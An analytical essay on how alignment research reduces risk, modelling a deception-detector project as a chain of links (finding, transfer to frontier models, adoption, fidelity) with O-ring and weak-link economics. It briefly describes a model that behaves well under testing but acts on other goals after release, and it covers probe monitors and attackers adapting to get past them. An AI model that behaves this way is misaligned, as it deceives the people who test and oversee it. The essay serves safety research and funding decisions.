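# Weakest links and O-ring structure in theories of impact for alignment research

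## How a research project is supposed to reduce risk, step by step

*Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research*, from the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), defines alignment research as the study of how to build and run AI systems so that they follow human intent, avoid harmful side effects and stay under human oversight and control. A finished project usually produces a paper, code or data. These make people safer only if someone who builds or runs powerful AI does something differently because of them, and the change helps.

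A theory of impact, which funders often call a "theory of change", describes the steps by which a piece of research should make the world better. A link is a step that must succeed for the later steps to matter.

Funders ask for a theory of impact because they have to choose between projects before there are any results. AISI's Alignment Project drew more than 800 applications to its first round. Staff shortlisted 101, helped those applicants sharpen their theories of change, and funded 60. *The Alignment Project Application Guidance* told applicants to outline "pathways for impact", such as how people would apply the findings in practice, and to consider what industry and regulators need. Schmidt Sciences, a philanthropic funder, asked in a 2026 call for a plausible argument that the work would meaningfully reduce risks from the most advanced AI. It said one common reason proposals fall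 short is that they don't state clearly what would happen if the project succeeded.

Written theories of impact can be very short. The entry on practical interpretability (the study of what goes on inside AI models) in *Shallow Review of Technical AI Safety, 2025* (2025) describes researchers developing monitoring tools that then have "immediate, measurable impact" on real safety problems. A one-sentence summary in a survey has to omit something, but this one omits a company's decision to install the tool, which a research grant doesn't secure.

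Some researchers distrust asking for a theory of change in advance. When Google DeepMind's interpretability team explained its turn towards practical problems in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, a commenter objected that it is nearly impossible to give one for the most important breakthroughs, such as Newton's or Darwin's. Another commenter answered that most progress comes from incremental work. The objection seems strong for basic theory, where there is nothing yet for anyone to adopt, but it is much weaker for a tool that has no effect until a company uses it. ARM Fund, which pays for work on AI risk, leaves room for both views in *Our grantmaking process*. It prefers "a concrete vision" of how a project helps but will back a vaguer case if the project looks good enough.

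### A deception detector in six links

Suppose a funder is considering a method for detecting when an AI model is being deceptive. In 2026, for example, Schmidt Sciences offered grants of $300,000 to $1 million for interpretability methods that detect deceptive behavior and steer models away from it. It wanted tools that work in realistic use, not just on the usual academic benchmarks, and that outperform methods needing no access to a model's internals.

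The usual tool for detecting deception is a probe. As a language model processes text, each of its layers computes lists of numbers called activations. A probe is a small classifier, sometimes just a weighted sum, that computes a score from these numbers. Researchers train it on examples labeled deceptive or honest. Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025), in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, describe how a working detector could help guard against a model that behaves well while its developer is testing it but acts on other goals once it is released. A developer could run the detector during safety tests or in everyday use, and could also use it in training to make deception rarer.

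Six links connect the grant to any reduction in risk. Frontier models here are the most capable models, and frontier developers are the companies that train them, such as Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind.

| Link | Who controls it | What would show that it succeeded |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1. The finding holds | The research team | Other teams get the same detection rate, with tolerably few false alarms, on cases that really are deception |
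| 2. It carries over to frontier models | The researchers and the developer, since only the developer can open up its own models | The detector works on the newest models, in the long and messy tasks that people give them |
| 3. A developer tries it | A technical team inside the company | An internal test on the company's own model and traffic |
| 4. The developer keeps it in production | Whoever answers for the product's cost and speed | The detector is still running several model releases later |
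| 5. The developer uses it with fidelity | The engineers who set it up and the staff who handle alarms | Settings and coverage match those that worked in research, and someone acts on the alarms |
| 6. Its use prevents harm | The developer in part; attackers and the model's own behavior also matter | Harmful acts fail with the detector on that succeed with it off |

The first link is hard because testing a detector requires examples of deception with labels researchers can trust, and Smith and colleagues argue that the field doesn't have them. A model trained to give wrong answers to anyone called Alice may only be responding by reflex. A model told to act as a liar in a story may just be following instructions. A prompt can also change what a model treats as true, in which case contradicting its earlier answer isn't lying. A detector could do well on these easy cases and still miss the deception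 that worries safety researchers, which a model chooses for what it will make someone else believe. Researchers could instead look for statements the model represents as false and leave its intentions aside. Smith and colleagues think this helps but expect it to run into similar trouble.

*Building Better Deception Probes Using Targeted Instruction Pairs* (Natarajan, Jain and colleagues, 2026) reports that earlier deception probes failed even in straightforward scenarios and flagged honest answers as deceptive. Training probes on specific kinds of deception improved the results.

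Even a very high headline score can overstate how well a detector will work in practice. *AgentDecept* (2026) tested probes on records of AI agents, models that carry out tasks with software tools. The probe for falsification had an AUROC of 0.979, meaning it would rank a randomly chosen positive case above a randomly chosen negative one about 98% of the time. But with the alarm set to go off on 2% of harmless turns, it caught 56.8% of the falsified runs. The second number matters more to a developer, who can't run a detector without choosing an alarm threshold.

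The newest evidence on the second link, carrying over to frontier models, is encouraging. Open Philanthropy's *Request for Proposals* (2025) noted that interpretability methods had rarely beaten methods that look only at a model's inputs and outputs. *Telling FIBS* (2026) tested probes for falsehood on nine models. On one of the largest, Qwen3.5-397B, the best-placed probe flagged 25 to 28 percentage points more of the steps after misbehavior began than a monitor built on another large model, Kimi K3. The two approaches were closer when measured by AUROC, though probes still scored higher on two of the three largest models.

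But anyone can download the weights (the numbers that define a model) of those models. A probe reads a model's activations, so an outside team can't fit one to Claude or Gemini unless the developer gives it access. *AgentDecept* partly worked around this by having an open model, GLM-4.7-Flash, process transcripts of Gemini's behavior and probing the open model. The link also has to hold for every new model, and Open Philanthropy expects many current safety techniques to break down once AI is capable enough.

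The conditions of use change as well as the models. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) describes probes built at Google DeepMind to spot users asking for help with cyberattacks. They are related to the deception detector but target misuse by people. Probes trained on short prompts did badly on long ones, and training on long prompts raised the cost more than tenfold. The team redesigned the probe to pick out the highest-scoring points in a text, because an average can hide a short harmful passage in a long harmless one. The redesign and more varied training data helped a good deal, but determined attempts to trick the model remained a problem.

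The third and fourth links make up adoption, which is a developer's decision to use a safety technique or finding in training, testing or running its models, and to keep using it. The two links are separate because a trial takes staff time once, while a tool in production adds to the cost of every request. Probes have an advantage here because they reuse numbers the model has already computed. Kramár and colleagues point out that having a second model of similar ability watch every exchange could double the cost of running the service. Their best probes performed about as well as language-model classifiers at less than a ten-thousandth of the cost, and passing the uncertain 8% of cases to a language model cut errors further. Google now runs misuse probes that draw on this work in the public versions of Gemini.

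So a probe can reach production. It is less clear how far this applies to work funded by an outside grant, because these researchers worked for the developer and had access to its models and samples of its traffic. A university team would need someone inside the company to want the probe. Adoption may also depend on the stage at which a tool is used. Google DeepMind's interpretability team lists cheap monitors for deception and sabotage among the ways its work could help. But it expects that methods that use a model's internals during training would need significant success before anyone put them into production, because they require large changes to the usual training systems.

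Fidelity is how closely a developer's use of a technique matches the use that made it work in research. At the 2% setting, the falsification probe would raise 20,000 false alarms a day on a service that handles a million harmless turns daily, and a manager might reasonably ask for half that. *AgentDecept* found that at 1% the probe catches only 18.9% of the falsified runs, a third of what it catches at 2%. The company could still truthfully report that it monitors for deception. Fidelity could also fail in more ordinary ways, for example if the detector covers only some of the traffic or the alarms go to a queue that nobody reads.

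The last link is the hardest to observe, because nobody can count harms that didn't happen. A detector might run as designed but raise the alarm only after the damage is done. Attackers can also adapt, and Kramár and colleagues say their methods do not significantly reduce the success of those who keep adjusting their approach. The best available evidence would probably come from comparing staged attacks with and without the detector.

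### The Challenger accident

Economists use the term "O-ring" for processes in which one failure can ruin everything. The term comes from the loss of the space shuttle Challenger, which broke apart shortly after launch in January 1986, killing all seven people on board. The Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident traced the loss to failed seals in one joint of the right-hand solid rocket motor and found no sign that any other part of the shuttle had contributed. The seals relied on rubber O-rings that worked properly only above 53°F, as Teitel recounts for History.com, and the launch pad that morning was at 36°F. Kremer (1993) opened *The O-Ring Theory of Economic Development* with this story and used the name for a model of production in which every task must succeed for the product to have its full value.

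Engineers at Morton-Thiokol, the company that made the Challenger's booster rocket motors, had been discussing the O-ring problem for years, according to *Power to Explore*, a history of NASA's Marshall Space Flight Center. The night before the launch, they warned that the cold could cause a disaster, but company executives and Marshall's project managers rejected a delay. Their failure to act on a sound finding is arguably a closer match to the troubles of alignment research than the failure of the O-ring itself.

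### Three meanings of "weakest link"

Someone who calls adoption, or testing, or anything else the weakest link may be making any of three claims.

The mildest claim about a link is that it is necessary, meaning that the project achieves nothing if the link fails. In the detector example this is true of all six links, so it doesn't help a funder decide which one to worry about. A stronger claim is that the link is less likely to succeed than any other. The claim that matters most to a funder is that the link is limiting, meaning that a given amount of extra money or effort would raise expected impact most if spent there.

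The least likely link and the limiting link can differ. Say the finding that a detector works has a 50% chance of holding up under honest testing, and the detector has a 20% chance of staying in production if everything before that goes well. A $500,000 grant to a university team might pay for much better examples of deception and raise the finding's chances to 75%, but leave the company's product decisions unchanged. For that funder, the limiting link is the finding, even though staying in production is less likely. A funder who could place engineers inside the company might face the opposite situation, so the best use of money can differ between funders even when the odds are the same.

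These claims are easy to confuse. The abstract of *Intermediate Goods, Weak Links, and Superstars*, an economics paper on why some countries are so much poorer than others, combines two ideas in one sentence, that a chain is only as strong as its weakest link and that problems at any point in a production chain can cut output substantially. If the first were strictly true, a problem at any other link would do no harm until that link became the weakest. Smith and colleagues call the design of tests for deception detectors "the primary bottleneck for progress" in research on AI deception. They may well be right about the research, but a developer might not run the detector even once good tests existed, so the remark doesn't settle where money would reduce risk most.

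### The question and the evidence

People in the field disagree about which link usually limits the impact of alignment research, though many suspect it is adoption by frontier developers. The Challenger accident gives some hope that a funder could find the limiting link before paying for the work, since the engineers knew where the danger was. But we can't tell from one accident, examined afterwards, how often such warnings turn out to be right.

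Economic theory can show what follows if links combine in a certain way, such as whether effort should go to the weakest link or be spread around, but not how likely each link is to hold. Medicine and public policy offer evidence on that, because they have long records of what happened to findings after publication, with enough cases to show where research tends to stall. However, hospitals and city governments are very different users of research from AI companies, and there are only a few frontier developers.

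Unlike records, controlled experiments can show whether evidence changes what people adopt. When researchers randomly assign who gets a piece of evidence, or how they get it, a later difference in adoption must come from that assignment rather than from the kind of person who seeks out evidence. Again, the results may not apply to frontier developers.

The most direct evidence is what those developers have put into practice, but it is also the most limited. They choose what to publish, and they are more likely to write a paper about a technique that reached production, like the Gemini probes, than about a trial they dropped. People who work in the field know about some of the dropped trials, so their judgement is useful, even though it is partly guesswork and many of them have a stake in the answer.

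## What the O-ring and weakest-link models say about where effort pays

Kremer wrote his 1993 model to explain why some countries are so much richer than others, but its central equation fits any product that passes through several tasks, each of which can spoil it. A firm's expected output is

E(y) = k^α × (q₁ × q₂ × … × qₙ) × n × B

where

- n is the number of tasks. In a car factory, one of them might be installing the brakes.
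- qᵢ is the quality of the work on task i, meaning the share of its maximum value that the product keeps, on average, after a worker has performed that task.
- B is output per worker, with one unit of capital, when everyone performs every task perfectly.
- k is the amount of capital, such as machinery, and α is a number between 0 and 1 that governs how quickly output grows as the firm adds capital.

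Kremer assumes that workers make mistakes independently of one another. He also assumes that a firm can't substitute quantity for quality, so two mediocre chefs can't replace one good chef.

Most of this drops out for a research project. A funder can fold capital, the number of tasks and everything else that doesn't depend on quality into B, and write each qᵢ as pᵢ, the chance that link i succeeds. That leaves the O-ring model in its simplest form:

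V = B × p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ

V is the project's expected impact, and B is its impact if every link holds.

Each pᵢ must be the chance that a link succeeds given that the earlier links have succeeded. For example, an estimate of the chance that a developer keeps a detector in production should assume that the detector worked and the trial went well. A funder who instead uses the rate at which companies keep any safety tool, good or bad, will probably get a number that is too low, because that rate includes the failures of bad tools, which the earlier links already count.

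A link can also partly succeed. Kremer points out that a q of 0.95 could describe a worker who ruins the product 5% of the time or one who always leaves it with 95% of its value. This is useful for fidelity, which is usually a matter of degree. If a developer ran the falsification probe from *AgentDecept* at the stricter alarm setting, where it catches a third as many bad runs, the fidelity link would be about 0.33 even though nothing had broken. But averages can mislead in safety work, because the formula gives the same value to a detector that is sure to cover a fifth of the traffic and one that has a one-in-five chance of covering all of it. If attackers can find the uncovered traffic, the first detector may be worth very little.

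### The return to improving one link

In the deception detector example, let B be the harm that a well-run detector would prevent on average, and measure V in units of B. B already accounts for the sixth link. Suppose, for illustration, that the other five links hold with probabilities 0.9, 0.6, 0.8, 0.2 and 0.7. Their product is 0.060, so the project would deliver 6% of its potential on average, even though four of the five links are each more likely than not to hold.

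To find what a small improvement in one link is worth, differentiate V with respect to that link and hold the others fixed:

∂V/∂pᵢ = B × (the product of all the other links) = V/pᵢ

Dividing by a small number gives a large one, so an extra percentage point is worth most at the weakest link.

| Link | Chance of success | V after adding 10 points to this link alone | Headroom |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
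| The finding holds | 0.9 | 0.067 | 1.11 |
| It carries over to frontier models | 0.6 | 0.071 | 1.67 |
| A developer tries it | 0.8 | 0.068 | 1.25 |
| The developer keeps it in production | 0.2 | 0.091 | 5.00 |
| The developer uses it with fidelity | 0.7 | 0.069 | 1.43 |

Raising the production link by ten points adds 0.030 to V, which is three times as much as the same increase adds at the next weakest link and four and a half times as much as it adds at the strongest.

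The weakest link loses this advantage if we measure improvements proportionally instead of in points. Raising any pᵢ by 10% of its current value raises V by 10%, so going from 0.2 to 0.22 does as much good as going from 0.6 to 0.66. In economic terms, V has an elasticity of 1 with respect to every link.

So the case for working on the weakest link depends on how much a given amount of effort improves each link. If a month of work adds the same number of points to any link, it does the most good at the weakest one. If it multiplies any link by the same factor, the choice makes no difference. A month of work might instead remove a tenth of a link's remaining failures, as an extra round of checking might. Then spending it on the production link would raise that link from 0.2 to 0.28 and V by 40%, while spending it on the finding would raise that from 0.9 to 0.91 and V by about 1%. A funder can't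 learn from the algebra which of these cases is closest to the truth, and the answer probably differs from link to link.

V/pᵢ is the product of the other links, so the return to working on a link doesn't depend on how weak that link is. The weakest link is the best target within a project only because all the other links are stronger. In a different project that also has a 0.2 chance of staying in production, but whose other four links are all at 0.3, ten extra points at production would add only 0.0008, about 37 times less than in the detector project. Weak adoption is therefore a good reason to fund adoption work only if there is something good to adopt.

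Reliability engineers use the same derivative to measure how important a component is to a system, as Birnbaum proposed in 1969. In *Component Importance*, lecture slides from the Norwegian university NTNU, Rausand shows that it equals the probability that the component is critical, meaning that the system works if the component works and fails if it doesn't. For the production link that probability is 0.30, so in 30% of cases everything else goes right and the outcome depends only on the company's decision.

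Rausand recommends starting a reliability study with rough estimates, calculating each component's importance, and spending most of the effort on better data for the components that matter most. This approach also works well for grants. If the true chance of staying in production is 0.1 and not 0.2, V is half what the funder thought. The same ten-point error in the probability of the finding would change V by only a ninth. The derivative assumes that improving one link leaves the others unchanged. When components depend on each other, as Miziuła and Navarro point out in *Birnbaum importance measure for reliability systems with dependent components*, definitions of importance that normally agree give different results.

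### Headroom, and the price of avoiding a link

A link's headroom is the factor by which expected impact would grow if that link were certain to succeed, which equals 1 divided by the link's chance of success. The production link has a headroom of 5, so guaranteeing that the developer would keep the detector running would raise V from 0.060 to 0.302. Guaranteeing that the finding was right would raise V only to 0.067.

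Headroom is an upper limit on the gain from improving a link. Rausand uses a similar measure, "improvement potential", which is the difference a perfect component would make instead of the ratio. Because nobody can make a component perfect, he adds a "credible" version that uses the best reliability anyone could realistically achieve. Using achievable improvements can change how the links rank. Suppose the most a funder could do is raise production from 0.2 to 0.25 or carrying over from 0.6 to 0.9. The first change would bring V to 0.076 and the second to 0.091. For this funder, carrying over is the limiting link, although its headroom is a third of production's.

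Funders can also use headroom to judge the most they should give up to avoid a link altogether. In Kremer's model, firms choose how many tasks their product involves. A more complex product is worth more if everything goes right but has more chances for mistakes, so only firms with very reliable workers should attempt it. Firms stop adding tasks when the proportional gain in value from one more equals −log q, which for reliable workers is roughly the chance of a mistake.

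For a research chain, this means an extra link with success chance p is worth including only if it multiplies B by at least 1/p. A link with a 95% chance of success must raise B by about 5%, and one with a 20% chance must make B five times as large. So a funder should prefer a modest improvement to a detector the company already runs over a new method that needs a new product decision with a 20% chance of approval, unless the new method would do more than five times as much good.

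### When only the worst link counts

In the weakest-link model, the value of the whole equals that of its worst step:

V = B × min(p₁, p₂, …, pₙ)

The detector project is now worth 0.2. Raising production from 0.2 to 0.3 makes the project worth 0.3, but raising the chance of carrying over from 0.6 to 0.7, or even to 1, leaves it at 0.2. Each gain in production adds the same amount to the project's value until production reaches 0.6. The two links are then equally weak, and the funder has to raise both to gain anything more.

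If a point costs the same at every link, a funder should start by raising production to 0.6 under either model. The models differ more when the funder can't improve the worst link. Suppose an outside funder can't influence product decisions but could pay for research that raises the chance of carrying over from 0.6 to 0.9. Under the O-ring model, the project's expected impact grows by half, which might well justify the grant. Under the weakest-link model, it doesn't grow at all. Two people could therefore agree that adoption is the worst link and still disagree about whether to keep funding research.

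Even the O-ring model limits what research can achieve. Making production alone certain would raise V from 0.060 to 0.30, while making the four other links certain instead would raise it to 0.20. *Past Automation and Future A.I* (Jones and Tonetti, 2026) finds the same kind of ceiling in a model of economic growth. Even with infinite output of every other task, the economy produces no more than its scarcest task allows, and with finite output of the others it produces less.

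The O-ring model seems to describe a single project better, because the chance that several things all happen is a product of chances. The weakest-link model, which takes the minimum, better describes capacities that limit the field as a whole. Suppose the safety teams at frontier developers have time to try ten outside techniques a year, and outside researchers produce thirty that deserve a trial. Each project then has a one-in-three chance of passing the adoption step, and the product formula works for a funder assessing any one of them. But if funders paid for ten more good projects, the teams would still try only ten techniques, and each project's chance would fall to one in four. The extra projects could help only if they were better than those they displaced.

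### One formula that joins the two

Charles Jones, an economist at Stanford, has done the most to develop the weakest-link idea since Kremer. *The Weak Link Theory of Economic Development* (Jones 2007) uses the example of setting up a sock factory in China, which requires thread, knitting machines, healthy workers, reliable electricity, export licences and buyers, among other things. A manual on making socks isn't much use to an owner who can't import the machines. Similarly, a research paper on detecting deception isn't much use to an AI developer who lacks something else needed to apply it.

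Jones models such a process with a constant elasticity of substitution (CES) function. For n links it is

M = [(p₁^ρ + p₂^ρ + … + pₙ^ρ) / n]^(1/ρ)

The number ρ sets how far a strong link can make up for a weak one, which the elasticity of substitution, 1/(1 − ρ), measures. With ρ = 1, the formula gives the ordinary average, so a gain at one link fully offsets an equal loss at another. As ρ falls, the weak links count for more. The result approaches the geometric mean, the nth root of the product, as ρ approaches 0, and the minimum as ρ goes to minus infinity.

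Differentiating M shows how much each link matters. A 1% improvement in link i raises M by a percentage equal to

pᵢ^ρ / (p₁^ρ + p₂^ρ + … + pₙ^ρ)

The detector's five links give these values:

| ρ | M | Gain from a 1% improvement at the 0.2 link | Gain from a 1% improvement at the 0.9 link |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 (ordinary average) | 0.64 | 0.06% | 0.28% |
| 0 (geometric mean) | 0.57 | 0.20% | 0.20% |
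| −1 (harmonic mean) | 0.48 | 0.48% | 0.11% |
| −5 | 0.28 | 0.99% | less than 0.001% |
| minus infinity (minimum) | 0.20 | 1% | 0 |

At ρ = −5, the worst link already determines the outcome almost entirely, so a funder can think that work on strong links is close to useless without believing in a strict minimum. When links tend to succeed or fail together, the chain's probability of success can also move from the product of the links' probabilities towards the lowest of them.

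The O-ring model uses the product itself rather than the geometric mean. For the detector, the geometric mean is 0.57 and the product is 0.57 to the fifth power, or 0.060. Anything that raises one raises the other, so a funder would rank the links the same way with either. But their sizes differ a great deal, and Jones criticizes Kremer on this basis. Suppose workers in rich countries never make mistakes and workers in poor countries succeed at each task half the time. With five tasks, Kremer's formula makes the rich countries 32 times as rich as the poor ones. The geometric mean makes them only twice as rich, and it still has the O-ring property that one complete failure reduces output to zero. Jones concludes that the huge gap comes from an arbitrary assumption about returns to scale, not from the O-ring story.

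The criticism is serious for a theory of national income. It has less force for a research chain, where multiplying the links is how probabilities combine, but it does reveal a problem with counting links. Five links at 0.5 give a project a 3% chance. If an analyst splits each link into two and gives all ten a chance of 0.5, the figure drops to 0.1%, although nothing about the project has changed. Kremer notes that we can treat a waiter as doing one task with a quality of 0.97 or three tasks with a quality of about 0.99 each. Similarly, if an analyst splits a 0.5 link in two, each half needs a chance of about 0.71. A tiny product at the end of a very long chain may reflect how finely someone divided the steps more than it reflects the project.

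Real economies may be less fragile than either model implies. Jones (2010), in *Intermediate Goods and Weak Links in the Theory of Economic Development*, reports that complementarity often has smaller effects than expected because firms find substitutes. The economists and podcast hosts Benzell and Fradkin, in *The classic model that shows why AI exposure could increase wages*, think O-ring logic fits smaller units better. They put its weight at about 80% for an individual worker and 20% to 30% for a whole economy. These are off-the-cuff guesses, but the reasoning is plausible, since an economy has many more ways to reorganize around a weak link than one person does. A single research project seems closer to the individual worker, while the field of alignment research has more room to reorganize, for example by reaching the same goal through parallel routes.

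### Concentrating money on the same project

With several projects to choose from, the O-ring model has a further implication, which Kremer calls matching. A firm whose other workers are all reliable gains the most from one more reliable worker, so it outbids its rivals, and good workers end up together. McDonald's doesn't hire famous chefs, as Kremer puts it, and the Paris restaurant Maxim's doesn't hire teenage waiters. The mathematical reason is that improving one link raises the return to improving another:

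∂²V/∂pᵢ∂pⱼ = V/(pᵢ × pⱼ)

which is positive as long as no link is at zero.

Suppose two projects would be worth the same if they succeeded, and each has two links, a finding and its adoption, that must both hold. If each link has a 0.9 chance of holding in one project and a 0.3 chance in the other, their total expected value is 0.81 + 0.09 = 0.90. If each project instead has one 0.9 link and one 0.3 link, the total is 0.27 + 0.27 = 0.54. The links are equally strong on average in both cases, but the expected impact is 40% lower when each project pairs a strong link with a weak one.

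A funder can therefore gain more by concentrating grants on one project than by spreading them. Suppose both projects start at (0.3, 0.3), with a total value of 0.18, and the funder can afford two grants, each of which lifts one link to 0.9. The first grant adds 0.18 wherever it goes. The second adds another 0.18 if it goes to the other project, for a total of 0.54, but it adds 0.54 if it lifts the remaining link in the first project, for a total of 0.90. Giving both grants to the same project would still be better if the second raised the remaining link to only slightly above 0.5.

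If the projects in this example succeed or fail independently, concentrating the money lowers the risk that they all fail. The chance that at least one succeeds is 83% with both grants in one project and 47% with the grants spread out.

A funder who pays only for research, across many projects, tends to produce the mixed arrangement, in which strong findings have poor prospects of adoption. On Kremer's reasoning, such a funder would often do better to pay for the work of getting a few of the best findings adopted by a company. This fits the advice to work on the weakest link, since a funder should choose a project whose other links are strong and then spend on the weak one.

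The advantage of concentrating grants doesn't depend on the exact formula. It is starker under the minimum model, where one grant to each project leaves the total at 0.6, while two grants to one project double it to 1.2. With the geometric mean, spreading the grants gives 1.04 and concentrating them gives 1.20. Kremer shows more generally that workers of similar skill are matched together as long as improving one link raises the return to improving another. This pattern reverses when one worker is a backup for another, such as a second pilot, because a strong backup is most useful to a weak pilot.

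The weaker assumption is that a second grant to the same project can do nearly as much as the first. A funder who knows how to improve findings but has no contacts inside AI companies may be unable to raise the adoption link to 0.5. In that case, the funder does best by spreading the money over findings, and the larger gain depends on another funder who can work on adoption.

### How a change at one link affects the rest

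Because the links multiply one another, a fall in the quality of one lowers the value of improving the others. Kremer considers an economy in which machine maintenance and accounting both fall to half their former quality. Output drops by 75%, and so does the return to skill in every other task. Workers in those tasks then have less reason to invest in their skills, which lowers output further. Alignment researchers could be discouraged in the same way. If developers became half as likely to keep safety tools in production and used them with half the fidelity, a more accurate detector would be worth a quarter as much, and a talented researcher might reasonably work on something else.

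Firms sometimes respond to an unreliable supplier by doing the work themselves. When McDonald's couldn't buy good enough beef in Russia and wasn't allowed to import it, it arranged its own production. Safety research inside a frontier developer, like Google DeepMind's work on misuse probes, has a similar advantage because it depends less on outside organizations. But Kremer notes that a firm that takes on more steps becomes vulnerable to a breakdown at any of them.

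Strong links need protection too. If the chance that the finding holds fell from 0.9 to 0.45, the detector project would lose half its value, just as it would if production fell from 0.2 to 0.1. *A.I. and Our Economic Future* (Jones, 2026) makes a similar point about society as a whole. Weak links delay the benefits of AI because nearly all of them have to improve before growth takes off, but they may speed up the risks because a bad actor needs to damage only one.

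Improving one link also raises the return to improving the others. *O-Ring Automation* (Gans and Goldfarb, 2026) models a worker who divides a fixed amount of time among tasks whose qualities multiply. When a machine takes over one task, the worker can spend more time on the rest, and doing them well becomes more valuable. If AI tools made it much easier to adapt detectors to new models, raising that link from 0.6 to 0.9, the return to an extra point at the production link would grow by half. So as AI takes over more of the research, human effort spent getting results adopted should become more valuable, as long as AI does the research well.

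People may not be able to move to the remaining tasks. Benzell doubts that skills transfer so easily, since a tall basketball player couldn't trade height for agility if height stopped mattering. Likewise, someone who is very good at training probes may be no good at persuading a product manager to run one.

All these calculations also assume that links respond smoothly to effort, but a company's decision may not. *Chaining Tasks, Redefining Work* (Demirer, Horton and colleagues, 2026) models a firm that must complete every step in a sequence and can hand runs of neighboring steps to AI, with a person checking only the last step of each run. Small improvements in the AI may change little until it is reliable enough for a longer run, and then the firm reorganizes the work all at once. Adoption of a safety tool could follow the same pattern. Four successive 10% cuts in a detector's running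 cost might not change any company's decision, while a fifth brings the cost under some manager's limit. A funder who saw no response to the first four cuts would be wrong to conclude that cost didn't matter.

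## When a chain is the wrong model

The calculations so far assume that a project has one path to impact and that the path breaks if any link fails. Some projects don't fit these assumptions, and for them a weak adoption link can matter much less than calculated.

### More than one route

A finding about deception might reach the world through a second developer, through a regulator who writes it into a testing requirement, or through later researchers who build something better on it. If either of two routes is enough, the project fails only when both fail. For independent routes with chances a and b, the chance that at least one succeeds is

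1 − (1 − a)(1 − b)

The deception detector's five links had chances of 0.9, 0.6, 0.8, 0.2 and 0.7. The last three depend on the developer, and they multiply to 0.112. Suppose that, once the detector works on frontier models, there is also a 0.4 chance that a government requires every frontier model to pass an outside test that uses it. Suppose too that such a test would prevent as much harm as a well-run detector inside the company. The chance that at least one route succeeds is then 1 − 0.888 × 0.6 = 0.467. Both routes depend on the finding holding and carrying over to frontier models, so V is 0.9 × 0.6 × 0.467 = 0.252, about four times the 0.060 from the developer's route alone.

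The second route also changes where money does the most good.

| Link raised by 10 points | Gain in V, developer's route only | Gain in V, both routes |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The finding holds | 0.007 | 0.028 |
| It carries over to frontier models | 0.010 | 0.042 |
| The developer keeps it in production | 0.030 | 0.018 |

A funder who forgot about the regulator would pay for adoption work at the company, even though the same improvement in carrying over would do more than twice as much good.

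However, many apparent second routes don't qualify. Each developer protects only its own models, so if one adopts the finding, the other still needs to. A route through later research usually needs a developer too. If the same product manager makes the decision on both routes, that decision is a shared link and belongs outside the formula, along with the finding and whether it carries over.

### When only the best attempt counts

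Economists have a more general way to describe how efforts combine. Hirshleifer (1983), in *From weakest-link to best-shot*, distinguished three kinds of public good, which benefit everyone whether or not they contributed. Everyone gets the sum of all contributions from a summation good, the smallest contribution from a weakest-link good, and the largest from a best-shot good. Varian, in *System Reliability and Free Riding*, illustrates this with the defense of a city. If safety depends on the strength of one wall, the builders' efforts add up. If it depends on the height of the wall at its lowest point, only the worst builder's effort counts. If the city has several walls and safety depends on the highest one, only the best builder's effort counts. Many real systems mix these cases, and Cornes (2007) studies "weaker-link" and "better-shot" goods that lie between the extremes.

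According to Hirshleifer, best-shot goods tend to arise when there is a single prize of overwhelming importance that anyone's effort might win. A reliable alignment method could be such a prize, since others could copy it once one team succeeded. This gives funders a reason to pay for research even if adoption is the harder step. People are most tempted to leave a good to someone else when it is a best-shot good, and the experiments in Harrison and Hirshleifer (1989), *An Experimental Evaluation of Weakest Link/Best Shot Models of Public Goods*, strongly confirmed that prediction.

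Adam Mastroianni similarly argues in his newsletter, Experimental History, that science as a whole is a "strong-link problem". He compares it to music, where people listen to what they like and ignore the rest. Food safety is instead a "weak-link problem", because one deadly product does harm that no number of excellent products can undo. Scientists eventually dropped phlogiston and the luminiferous ether and kept better theories. On this view, peer review and large replication projects put too much effort into stopping bad work, and reviewers block some of the best work because they are wary of anything novel or risky. A funder who agreed would back bold projects and not worry much if most of them failed.

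This is fairly persuasive about discovery over long periods. But Mastroianni concedes that frauds can mislead people for a while and that sorting good ideas from bad can take longer than a human lifetime. An AI developer choosing a detector for its next model can't wait that long. One reader replied that applied research is more of an "average level" problem, since people who use many small findings at work need most of them to be reasonably good. The reader mentioned a doctor who complains that some very common prescriptions are based on weak research.

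Discovery in a field can also be best-shot even though each discovery must pass through a chain before anyone uses it. Suppose each attempt to invent a good detector has an independent 30% chance of success, one success is enough, and a company has a 20% chance of adopting a successful detector. With one attempt, the chance of a good detector in use is 0.06. Five attempts raise it to 0.166 and ten to 0.194, but more attempts can never raise it above 0.20. Going from ten attempts to twenty adds less than 0.006, whereas keeping ten attempts and raising the chance of adoption by ten percentage points would add 0.097.

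So if the strong-link view of science is right, adoption is more likely to be the limiting link, because the field gets many tries at discovery but only the same few companies can adopt the results. The exception is a discovery good enough to change a company's decision. A detector that cost almost nothing and never raised a false alarm would probably have a much better than 20% chance of being adopted.

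### Links that succeed and fail together

Multiplication also goes wrong when one cause drives several links and the analyst estimates each link separately. Suppose there is a 50% chance that a company's leaders are committed to safety, and that their commitment affects both whether the company keeps a detector and how well it uses it.

| | Leaders committed | Leaders not committed | Overall |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
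| Keeps the detector in production | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.50 |
| Uses it with fidelity | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.50 |
| Does both | 0.81 | 0.01 | 0.41 |

The true chance is 0.41, not the 0.25 that comes from multiplying the two overall figures. The second factor should be the chance of fidelity given that the company kept the detector. This is higher, at 0.82, because a company that kept the detector probably has committed leaders.

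The gap of 0.16 is the covariance of the two links, a standard measure of how far they move together. Huseby and Dahl prove in their reliability lecture slides, *STK3405*, that when the parts of a series system are associated in this way, assuming independence makes the system look less reliable than it is. Dubey, Sahi and Wang (2024) give a simple case in *Putting all eggs in one basket*, where a manufacturer needs two inputs from one supplier and each shipment arrives with probability p. The manufacturer gets both inputs with probability p if they are shipped together, but only p² if they are shipped separately. Shipping them together also makes it more likely that nothing arrives. In the example of the company's leaders, both links fail 41% of the time, compared with 25% if they were independent, and exactly one fails 18% of the time instead of 50%.

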